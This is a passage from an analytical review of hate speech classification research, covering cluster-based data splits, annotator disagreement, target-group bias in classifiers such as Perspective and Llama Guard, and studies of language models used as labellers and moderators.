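Holding out a group assumes that the target is what makes a post unfamiliar to a classifier. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, let a language model determine which posts were unfamiliar, in three steps:

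1. They trained a language model to detect hate and recorded its internal representation of each post, a list of numbers that is similar for posts the model treats alike.
2. They grouped posts with similar representations into clusters. They then assigned whole clusters to the test data until it held 10% of the posts, with the same proportion of hate as the training data.
3. They trained new models on the remaining posts and tested them on the held-out clusters.

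In the harder of two versions of the split, the test clusters lie close together and far from the other clusters. On a Reddit corpus, F1 for hateful posts was about 82 with a random split and mostly between 0 and 25 with the harder split. On HateXplain, macro F1 started between 60 and 66 and fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three.

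Züfle and colleagues had set aside another 10% of HateXplain at random. Models trained on the hard split did about as well on those posts as models trained on a random split, so the training data did not cause the poor results on the hard test set. The models had learned the task in general but failed on one part of it. The randomly chosen posts were not completely independent, because the researchers had also used them to tune the models that produced the clusters.

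Target groups did not explain these failures. Across the HateXplain splits, the drop in F1 had a correlation of only 0.21 with the number of target groups under-represented in training, which was not statistically significant. Word overlap had a stronger correlation, −0.51, meaning that splits whose training and test posts shared more words tended to have smaller drops. Under-represented categories of hateful keywords also correlated significantly with the drop, at 0.32 on HateXplain and 0.47 on Reddit. No single property explained the difficulty on both corpora.

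This is compatible with the large differences that Yoder and colleagues found, because they removed a group from the training data altogether, while Züfle and colleagues' splits only made some groups rarer. Counting under-represented groups is also a crude measure, because it ignores how many test posts attack them. The weak correlation means that classifiers have serious weaknesses that a target-disjoint split would not find, but unfamiliar target groups can still reduce performance.

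Annotator disagreement is another possible explanation. In the RoBERTa model's representation of HateXplain, the held-out posts lay between the hateful and the harmless regions, where one would expect to find posts that annotators disagree about. Züfle and colleagues did not test for disagreement. Researchers could use HateXplain's individual votes to check whether annotators split more often on posts in the held-out clusters than on the rest.

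Züfle and colleagues recommend their splits for research, not for predicting how well a classifier will perform on a platform. They expect random splits to overestimate real performance and their own splits to underestimate it.

### Disputed posts and wrong target labels

Teams that discard disputed posts before splitting the data make every kind of test easier and can hide differences between groups. Suppose a test set has 100 hateful posts about each of two groups, and a classifier catches 90% of the posts that annotators agreed on but 50% of the disputed ones.

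| Group | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Recall on all posts | Recall without disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Second | 60 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The classifier misses almost twice as many posts about the second group as about the first, but the test without disputed posts shows no difference between the groups. This could happen to a group that people mostly attack through allusions and stereotypes. The numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic, since Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on disputed HateXplain posts than on agreed ones. A team that wants cleaner training data can avoid the problem by splitting the data first and removing disputed posts only from the training set.

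Disagreement about the target causes a different problem in a target-disjoint split, because the split uses the target labels to keep a group out of training. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hateful posts about Muslims, and 100 of them are labelled "immigrants". A team that holds out everything labelled "Muslims" will leave those 100 posts in the training data, so the classifier will be trained on posts about the group it was meant to be tested on without any training examples. Parent and colleagues' random forest gained 20 points from about 160 added tweets, so a leak of this size could matter.

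Errors in the other direction also make the result look better. Suppose 100 posts about familiar groups are wrongly labeled "Muslims" and make up a tenth of the test data. If recall is 0.80 on familiar groups and 0.40 on Muslims, the measured recall would be 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44, before counting any benefit from the leaked training posts.

Missing labels have a similar effect. The mosque comment has no majority target, so a team that holds out posts labelled "Muslims" may leave it in the training data. In the Gab Hate Corpus, harmless posts have no target labels, so those that mention Muslims can also stay in. A classifier could then see Muslims mentioned in training only in harmless posts and learn that posts mentioning Muslims are safe. That would lower its recall on the held-out group and make it look worse at generalising than it is.

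The individual votes in HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech allow a stricter split. A team can exclude from training every post for which even one annotator named the held-out group, then search the remaining posts for the group's name and common nicknames. A single vote would then keep the mosque comment out of the training data. The training set would be smaller, and posts whose target no annotator recognised would still get through.

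## What classifiers learn about target groups from these labels

Training reduces a classifier's average error over all posts and doesn't distinguish between words that attack a group and words that only name it. If posts containing "Muslims" are hateful more often than other posts, giving that word a higher hate score reduces the average error, but it also raises the scores of harmless posts about Muslims.

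### A group's name as evidence of hate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 training posts are hateful. The word "Muslims" appears in 50 posts, and 30 of those are hateful. A classifier that can only check for this word makes 200 errors if it flags nothing. If it flags the 50 posts, it makes 190 errors, because it misses 170 hateful posts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. Flagging the word raises accuracy from 80% to 81%, but it makes every harmless post that contains the word a false positive.

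Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, described this problem in early classifiers that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test data, the word was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in the rest. A classifier that combined the name with the other words by simple probability would calculate

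odds of toxicity = odds from the other words × 13

If a comment's other words give it a 10% chance of being toxic (odds of 1 to 9), adding "gay" raises the odds to 13 to 9, or a probability of 59%. A neural network can learn that the word is weak evidence of toxicity in a friendly sentence, but only if the training data contain enough friendly sentences with that word.

Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, to the 127,820 training comments. The passages contained the identity words most over-represented in toxic comments. In a control version, they added the same number of random passages instead. They trained each version ten times, tested it on template sentences, and added up how far each identity word's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose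 to 77.7 with the random ones. A total for 51 words cannot exceed 51 in a single run, so these figures presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the chosen passages reduced the average gap from about 15 percentage points to 10. The classifier's ability to rank ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed.

The team did not relabel any of the original comments. A shortage of harmless posts about a group can therefore cause false positives even if annotators make no mistakes.

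### Label errors that depend on the group

Mistakes by annotators can have the same effect. Suppose that, by a chosen standard, 22 of the 50 posts about Muslims are hateful, but annotators also labeled 8 harmless ones as hateful. The simple classifier's best score for the word is the share of these posts labeled hateful. With correct labels, that share is 0.44, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags none of the posts. The 8 wrong labels raise the share to 0.60, so the classifier flags all 50.

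If annotators overlook veiled attacks on a group, the share falls and the classifier misses more hate against that group. Errors that cancel out do less damage. If the annotators had also marked 8 hateful posts as harmless, the share would still be 0.44, although the wrong labels would make it harder for the classifier to learn from the other words. One-sided errors are a realistic concern because a majority vote can repeatedly overrule the same group of annotators.

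In a real classifier, the name has the most influence on posts whose other words don't clearly indicate a label. Annotators are also likely to disagree about these posts.

### Stereotypes and errors on Gab

Davani and colleagues linked stereotypes to annotators' labels in their first two studies. In Study 3, they tested whether classifiers' errors also follow stereotypes. They trained BERT 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the Gab Hate Corpus, and compared its predictions for the other 5,533 posts with the majority labels. They repeated the procedure with RoBERTa and a support vector machine. For each group name, they reused the warmth and competence scores from Study 2.

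The table gives the regression coefficients for these scores. A negative coefficient means fewer errors for groups that Wikipedia's language portrays as warmer or more competent.

| Classifier | F1 | False positives, warmth | False positives, competence | False negatives, warmth | False negatives, competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.2 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| RoBERTa | 47.7 | −0.04 | −0.15 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 |
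| Support vector machine | 35.4 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.09 |

BERT made more false positives and more false negatives on groups portrayed as cold or less competent. A one-point higher competence score was associated with about 20% fewer false positives and 10% fewer false negatives. A one-point higher warmth score was associated with about 8% fewer false positives and 4% fewer false negatives. All three classifiers showed the same pattern for false positives, but RoBERTa missed more hate against groups portrayed as competent.

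The practical size of these effects is unclear because Davani and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the scores. On the original scale, the highest competence score is 0.22, so a one-point difference between groups is impossible. A difference of 0.2 would be associated with only about 4% fewer false positives.

The error ratios are also unusual. The researchers divided a group's false positives by all posts that named the group, not only by the harmless ones, and did the same for false negatives. Yet they interpret BERT's ratio of 1.00 for "bisexual" as meaning that it flagged every harmless post with that word. (The ratio for "Buddhist" was 0.03.)

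Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless posts and misses 30% of hateful ones, whichever group they mention. It treats the groups alike, but the choice of denominator can still make its measured results differ between them.

| Posts that name the group | False positives | False negatives | False positive ratio | False negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 harmless, 10 hateful | 18 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
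| 50 harmless, 50 hateful | 10 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the Gab corpus, groups portrayed as less competent had more posts that a majority of annotators labeled as hate, as did the second group here. This difference alone could explain why BERT had more false negatives for those groups, but it would lower their false positives, so the false-positive result is the stronger of the two.

BERT's F1 of 48 means that its precision, its recall or both were below 50%, so a better classifier might make different errors. The 100 runs also reused the same posts, and each post was in the test data about 20 times. Repeating the runs reduces the influence of any one random split, but it does not add new posts or groups.

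### Changing only the name

Real posts about different groups also differ in topic and wording, which makes it hard to isolate how the group itself affects a classifier's score. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) avoided this problem by filling in each of 333 sentence templates from HateCheck with seven different groups. For each template, they measured how far each group's score was from the median of the seven.

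The detectors tested were Google's Perspective API, the academic models HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier based on Meta's language models. All five tended to give higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest differences, up to 33.9 percentage points for Black people, although its developers had trained it specifically to reduce bias.

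Only the group's name changed, so it must have caused the difference in score. But some differences may not be mistakes. One template is the claim that a group belongs in a zoo, which repeats an old racist comparison when the group is Black people but not when it is women. Jin and colleagues assume that both versions should get the same score.

The researchers then used a second collection of more varied posts, written by a language model, to see how these differences affect detection. Perspective caught most hate against the groups whose names raised its scores, but missed much of the hate against others. The researchers adjusted Perspective's scores by subtracting each group's average difference, then measured its performance again.

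| Target | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Women | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gay people | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

A correction based on the templates reduced the gaps on different posts, which suggests that the names caused part of the uneven recall. The correction barely changed the results for ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard, whose scores were mostly close to 0 or 1.

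The detectors also wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts expressed negative emotions. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 identify the emotions in each post and compared accuracy on harmless posts with positive and negative emotions. HateBERT's accuracy was 91% on the positive posts but only 32% on the negative ones. The figures were 85% and 48% for ToxDect-roberta, 95% and 83% for Perspective, and 98% and 94% for the larger Llama Guard. Some harmless posts with negative emotions condemn hate or express sadness about it, so a platform using the weaker detectors could silence people defending a group under attack.

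### Groups with few training posts

Posts about a small group contribute little to average error, so a classifier can do badly on them and still have a good overall score. In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on a public hate speech corpus. Its accuracy was 78% overall, but 41% for posts about Black women and 66% for posts about immigrants. The researchers call Black women an "under annotated" target because the corpus had only 144 training posts about them, not because annotators disagreed or each post had too few labels.

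| Target | Training posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 0.73 |
| Black people | 1,580 | 0.81 |
| Immigrants | 545 | 0.66 |
| South Asian people | 274 | 0.86 |
| Gay men | 217 | 0.43 |
| Black women | 144 | 0.41 |
| East Asian people | 144 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic people | 57 | 0.60 |

A shortage of training posts cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy for East Asian people was 33 points higher with the same number of posts. Shah and colleagues also looked at how many of the frequent words in posts about a group were common in the rest of the corpus. In the published figures for all 15 groups, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.36 with the number of training posts and 0.50 with this overlap. With so few groups, neither correlation is statistically significant.

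A direct test suggests that scarcity plays a role. When the researchers trained the classifier on increasing numbers of posts about Black people, its accuracy for that group improved. They did not repeat the test for Black women or gay men, the only two targets that combine two characteristics. Some of the figures may be imprecise because a group needed only 25 test posts to be included. With 25 posts, an accuracy of 41% would have a margin of error of about 19 points.

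Classifiers are least accurate on different groups in different corpora. When Shah and colleagues trained BERT on HateXplain, it was least accurate on posts labelled "African", at 54%, but in the first corpus Black people had one of the higher scores. A classifier's weakness on a group therefore depends on the corpus as well as on how people write about the group.

### Errors on disputed comments

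In November 2026, Bazaid and Zubiaga compared classifiers' errors with the votes on each comment, which none of the experiments above does. They studied sexism in a corpus of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect. Annotators were unanimous on 65.9% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on the majority labels and also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, without training it on the corpus. The three models were wrong on 30% to 45% of disputed comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones.

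Part of this gap comes from how the test counts errors. When annotators split 2–1, a model that copied one of them at random would be marked wrong on 33% of comments. In one sample of errors, the models had flagged 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". On 14 of the 19, one annotator had agreed with the models.

The trained models also missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist. Many of the comments that only these models missed contained a sexist generalisation within a longer text or told women what their role should be. A lack of obvious abusive words might explain the errors on unanimous comments, but annotator disagreement cannot.

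The models did not consistently score higher on dialects whose annotators agreed more. The Egyptian annotators were unanimous most often, on 70.5% of comments, but one of the two trained models had its lowest score on Egyptian comments and the other did about equally well on all three dialects. All the comments concern the same target group, women, so the study cannot show whether disagreement explains differences between target groups.

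### Common causes of disagreement and errors

Disagreement and errors can rise together even if neither causes the other. Suppose that 20% of the posts about one group and 40% of those about another are hard to interpret. Suppose also that annotators disagree on 60% of hard posts and 10% of easy ones, and that a classifier gets 40% of hard posts and 10% of easy ones wrong, regardless of who labelled its training data. Annotators would then disagree on 20% of the posts about the first group and 30% of those about the second, and the classifier would get 16% and 22% wrong.

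Missing context is one reason a post may be hard to classify. In the Arabic study, every model missed 14 of the sexist comments in the sample. Six of those comments were sexist only in light of the video or the surrounding thread, and the models received neither.

Pretraining is another possible common cause. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia before it was trained on Gab posts, and Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes in Wikipedia's language, so BERT could have absorbed the same associations without any influence from annotators. The support vector machine had no pretraining and used only the words in the Gab posts. Its false positives followed the same pattern, though less strongly, so pretraining is probably not the only cause. The annotators' judgements, the number of posts about each group and how often Gab users attacked that group could also have contributed.

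Davani and colleagues point out that false positives were more frequent for the groups that annotators disagreed about most, and they see this as a challenge to training on majority votes. But they trained all their classifiers on the same majority labels, so the study cannot show that other labels would have reduced the errors. Dixon and colleagues and Shah and colleagues provide better evidence of cause because they experimented with the training data, but they changed the number of posts, not the labels.

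### Relabelling the same posts

In *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance* (2021), Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler relabelled the 3,456 comments that crowd workers had considered abusive in two samples of Civil Comments, one random and one topic-based. The samples came from Razo and Kübler's study of sampling bias. Two of the researchers each handled one sample and discussed doubtful cases with the third researcher.

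The experts judged 1,875 of the comments, or 54%, not to be abusive. They classed 1,514 of these as argumentative, meaning the writer criticised or disagreed with something without insulting a person or group. Others contained harmless swearing or discussed abuse without being abusive. One comment originally labelled abusive praised a ramen restaurant and added that Portland does "kick a little ass".

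Lopez Long and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the new labels, and its macro F1 fell from 62.5 to 53.9 on the topic sample and from 65.0 to 58.8 on the random one. These scores do not show which labels produce the better classifier, because the researchers changed the training and test labels together. They also tested the crowd-trained classifier against the expert labels, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows results for the abusive class. The precision and F1 in the "crowd, expert" rows are calculated from the published figures.

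| Sample | Training labels | Test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Crowd | Crowd | 70 | 18 | 29 |
| Topic | Crowd | Expert | 37 | 22 | 28 |
| Topic | Expert | Expert | 54 | 5 | 10 |
| Random | Crowd | Crowd | 66 | 23 | 34 |
| Random | Crowd | Expert | 37 | 27 | 31 |
| Random | Expert | Expert | 47 | 12 | 20 |

When scored against the experts' labels, the classifier trained on crowd labels had a higher F1 on both samples than the one trained on expert labels. On the topic sample, it found four times as many of the abusive comments.

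This is direct evidence that different labels on the same posts can change a classifier substantially, but it does not show that crowd labels are better. Relabelling had cut the share of abusive comments from 8–9% to about 4%, and a classifier trained on fewer abusive examples tends to give lower scores. On the topic sample, the expert-trained classifier flagged about 80 comments and the crowd-trained one about 480. If both had flagged the same number, the expert-trained one might have done better.

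The crowd labels might also lead a classifier to confuse anger with hate. The classifier's labels matched the crowd workers' but not the experts' on 314 comments, 78% of which were argumentative. If annotators mark harsh criticism as abusive, a classifier can learn to treat a harsh tone as a sign of abuse. This may contribute to the problem that Jin and colleagues found, but they did not examine their detectors' training labels.

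The experiment has other limits as a study of disagreement. The experts did not review comments that the crowd had considered harmless, so they could remove abusive labels but not add any. They used more detailed guidelines than the crowd workers, and the design did not take their identities into account. Lopez Long and colleagues give no results by target group, so the study does not show whether relabelling would reduce errors for one group more than another.

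### Changing only the annotators

The earlier *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) did vary who supplied the labels. It trained some classifiers on men's toxicity labels and others on women's, then tested each kind on both men's and women's labels. The figures are for recall.

| Trained on | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

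Recall changed more when different annotators labeled the test data, which defines the correct answers, than when different annotators labeled the training data (0.04 versus 0.01). But the experiment covered toxicity in general, and annotators' gender may matter more for posts about women.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* comes closer to the comparison needed for target groups. Its African American, LGBTQ and control pools of raters each gave five ratings to every one of the same 25,500 comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and another third mentioned LGBTQ people. The odds of a more toxic rating were only about 4% higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. These averages hide larger differences in both directions. Each of the two pools differed from the control pool by at least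 one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments.

The researchers also trained a model on each pool's ratings and compared the models' scores. They argue that raters who share the identity under discussion can help make models more inclusive. Different scores alone would not show that one model treats a group more fairly. Only a few percent of the comments were toxic by average rating, so the models had few toxic examples to learn from.

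An experiment that isolates the effect of annotators on errors about a target group would need the following steps:

1. Collect hateful and harmless posts about several groups, and divide them once into training and test data.
2. Have in-group and out-group annotators label every post under the same guidelines, with the same number of labels per post.
3. Recruit a second out-group pool in the same way as the first, to show how much labels differ by chance.
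4. Train the same model on each pool's labels with identical settings, and repeat the training several times.
5. Set thresholds so that all the classifiers flag equally many posts. Otherwise a difference in the number of hate labels could look like a difference in judgement.
6. Test each classifier on every pool's labels, and compare false positives and false negatives for each target group.

If the in-group classifier's errors about a group clearly differed from those of the two out-group classifiers, and those two did not clearly differ from each other, the annotators would be the cause. If all three flagged harmless posts about Muslims equally often, the cause would more likely be the choice of posts, the pretraining or the wording.

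The pools might also differ in how predictable their labels are. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) found that crowd workers' social attitudes, measured by survey, affected how well classifiers could predict their labels. A classifier could therefore score higher with one pool because its members judge more consistently, even if they judge the target group no more accurately.

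A cheaper experiment would take one set of labels and change some of them for a single group. Researchers could relabel 5%, 10% and 20% of the harmless posts about Muslims as hateful, retrain the classifier each time and count its false positives on test posts whose labels were not changed. This would show how sensitive the classifier is to one-sided errors, but not how often real annotators make them.

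## When language models label or moderate posts

Teams now use large language models in two ways. A model can label thousands of posts to train a smaller classifier that is cheap enough to run on everything a platform receives. It can also judge each post directly from a written policy, without a training corpus. In *PersonaHate* (2026), published in November, language models also write the posts, in the voices of invented users. Several models then label these posts, which are used to train hate speech detectors.

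A model that answers once per post leaves no 2–1 vote like the one on the mosque comment. People may still disagree about the comment, but other choices now settle the matter:

- The prompt defines the possible targets. If it asks only about immigrants, a model that reads the comment as an attack on Muslims has no way to record that.
- The policy defines what counts as an attack.
- Where the wording leaves a question open, the answer depends on what the model learned in earlier training.
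- The human labels used to test the model still come from people who disagreed.

A platform that uses a language model to judge posts directly can change its next decision by editing the policy, but a classifier trained on the model's labels keeps applying the old policy until someone relabels the posts and retrains it.

Published moderation policies leave many cases unresolved. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several, including those of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, so a Black user's friendly use of the n-word should pass. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so it could support either allowing or prohibiting the same post.

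### Model labels for German TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used Llama 3.3 70B to select the 25,974 that concerned immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B each labelled all of these, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000. The researchers used the 1,200 comments with three to six human labels each for testing and the other 3,800, which had one human label each, for training.

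Annotators and models judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if it did both. Annotators agreed more about whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than about whether it portrayed immigrants negatively (0.43 to 0.49).

The team had first asked ten other workers a single yes-or-no question, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. Splitting the question probably raised agreement, but the team also selected its later annotators more strictly and dropped one for disagreeing too often with the rest.

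The table shows macro F1 for four small language models that the team trained on each set of labels. The cost for Qwen3.5 is an estimate of what rented computers would have cost.

| Source of labels | Training comments | Labelling cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
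| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | about 24,600 | $73 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the crowd's when the number of comments was the same. GPT-5.2's labels for all the comments produced better classifiers in three cases out of four, at about a tenth of the cost. The ranking was the same when the team scored the classifiers against soft labels instead of majority votes.

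The study also tested active learning, which repeatedly selects for labeling the comments expected to improve the classifier most. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or models. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that filtering comments by topic had already provided most of the benefit of selection.

Each human training label came from one person, and the six annotators had different thresholds, which made the labels weaker than they could have been. One annotator marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the others marked between 18% and 33%. A language model applies a more uniform threshold, which is easier for a classifier to learn. Using the majority label from three people for each comment might have trained better classifiers, but it would have cost three times as much.

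### Whether the errors fell on different posts

Hakimi and colleagues compared the labels by topic, using the 5,000 comments that people had also labelled. They do not report how many individual posts both kinds of classifier got wrong.

| Topic | Comments | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-5.2 | Flagged by Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.2 agrees with people | Qwen3.5 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
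| Border control | 51 | 33% | 82% | 88% | 51% | 37% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 63% | 92% | 50% | 68% |
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 34% | 49% | 75% | 71% |
| All comments | 5,000 | 23% | 28% | 37% | 83% | 78% |

On Islam, GPT-5.2 flagged 63% of the 38 comments and people flagged 66%, but about 9 of the model's 24 flags were on comments that people had not flagged, and it did not flag about 10 that they had. The model and people agreed on 50% of the comments, slightly less than the 54% expected if both had flagged at random at those rates. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows why similar totals are poor evidence that a model and people agree on individual comments.

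The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels reproduced part of this pattern. They made about two false positives for every false negative, as did those trained on human labels. But the share of their false positives that concerned border control was about five times the topic's share of the test comments, compared with 2.4 times for the classifiers trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so the overall scores hardly changed when the team left them out.

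An independent expert labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the other labels and agreed with the crowd majority on 88% and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, only the model had labelled the comment anti-immigrant. In the notes, the expert repeatedly attributed disagreements to Qwen3.5 either inferring a reference to immigrants that the text did not clearly contain or treating criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants. Human annotators disagreed over the same two points in tweets about gun control and other policies.

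The wording of the prompt affects the policy problem. GPT-5.2 flagged 30% of the 25,974 comments when given a single question and 22% when given two. Hakimi and colleagues credit the two-question format with the improvement, but the single-question prompt also defined opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, so the model may partly have been following a broader definition. The two-question prompt still listed demands for stricter borders as a sign of negative portrayal, which could contribute to the excess flags on border control.

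Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. Between 11% and 39% of their errors had a predicted probability above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' mistakes. The model-labelled training sets were more than six times as large, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

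### Models on the human scale of hatefulness

In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions of Measuring Hate Speech. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The researchers used the Rasch model described earlier, in which a severe annotator needs a more hateful comment before choosing a higher rating. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human answers, then estimated each language model's severity.

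On 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings, all nine models flagged content more readily than the median person. In a set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, which brought them closer to people. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.52, where a more severe rater is one who flags less readily.

The gap varied by question. After adjusting for their general severity, the models were still more likely to label a comment as hate speech, but less likely to label it as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide. A team that asks a model only "Is this hate speech?" can therefore expect more positive labels than one that builds a score from several specific questions.

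The order of the questions also affected some models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, putting genocide first and sentiment last, Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B. If it had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers in the original order, the probability of the more hateful one would drop to about 35% in the reversed order.

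The researchers then tested 14 target groups on 5,990 comments. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level.

| Target of the comment | How the models' ratings shifted |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine flagged more readily |
| Jews | Most flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Most flagged less readily |
| Black people | The less capable models flagged more readily, the more capable ones generally less |

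These shifts are relative to the human ratings. A model that flags anti-Muslim comments readily may be too sensitive to them, or the human annotators may have underrated them, and the Rasch model cannot distinguish between these explanations. The test also used only comments on which at least 75% of annotators had named the same target, so it provides little evidence about comments like the one about the mosque, where the target is in dispute.

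Adding more model judges, as *PersonaHate* does, would not remove a bias that all of them share. A majority vote among these nine judges would still flag comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicts.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model has its own leanings, a team might try to replace them with those of the group under attack by prompting it to answer as a member of that group. Giorgi and colleagues tested this approach on the same corpus. For each of the corpus's 135,556 human labels, they gave Solar, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, the annotator's age, gender, race and other recorded characteristics, and had it label the same post.

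Human annotators showed significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, while Solar showed them in only 65. Both showed a difference in 36 combinations, but the direction and strength of Solar's differences were unrelated to those of the human annotators (a correlation of −0.105). With so few cases, this rules out a close match but not a weak relationship in either direction. In one of the few matches, both men and Solar answering as men gave higher hate labels to posts about gay people.

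The descriptions had little effect on Solar's labels. On posts that had divided the human annotators, its labels with and without a description had a kappa of 0.72. The other three models' labels changed even less, with kappas of 0.79 for Phi-3, 0.88 for Llama 3 and 0.91 for Starling. All four models are small by current standards, and Solar matched the human labels only 66% of the time even without a description, so larger models might do better.

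Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, found clearer effects with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They had the models label 1,200 ToxiGen posts about six groups, once as a member of the group and once as an outsider, such as a Muslim and a Catholic for posts about Muslims. For every group, the labels given as a member matched ToxiGen's human labels more often. When labeling as members, the models generally missed less hate but flagged more harmless posts.

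That result does not show that the models answered as real members would, because ToxiGen does not match its annotators to the groups in its posts. ModelCitizens allows a better comparison because it includes ToxiGen posts rated by actual members and outsiders. In those ratings, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women found posts about their own groups less toxic than outsiders did. The in-group versions of the models flagged more, which is closer to the common assumption that members are more sensitive than to these members' ratings. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different questions and chose their outsiders differently.

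In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) found that models given different political ideologies differed in how readily they labeled content harmful. Their overall accuracy was similar, so a team that checked only accuracy would miss the difference.

### Moderation systems against in-group labels

In 2025, Suvarna and colleagues used ModelCitizens to test existing systems, treating the majority judgement of the targeted group's members as the correct answer. The test set had 669 posts, an average of 84 per group. The table shows accuracy overall and for three of the eight groups.

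| System | All posts | Black people | Asian people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 50.7% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on in-group labels | 75.2% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 85.0% |

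By these labels, 40% of the corpus is toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective did no better than that, and OpenAI's system did only slightly better. With about 84 posts per group, differences of less than ten points between groups could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also combines false positives with false negatives, so it does not show whether a system silences a group or fails to protect it.

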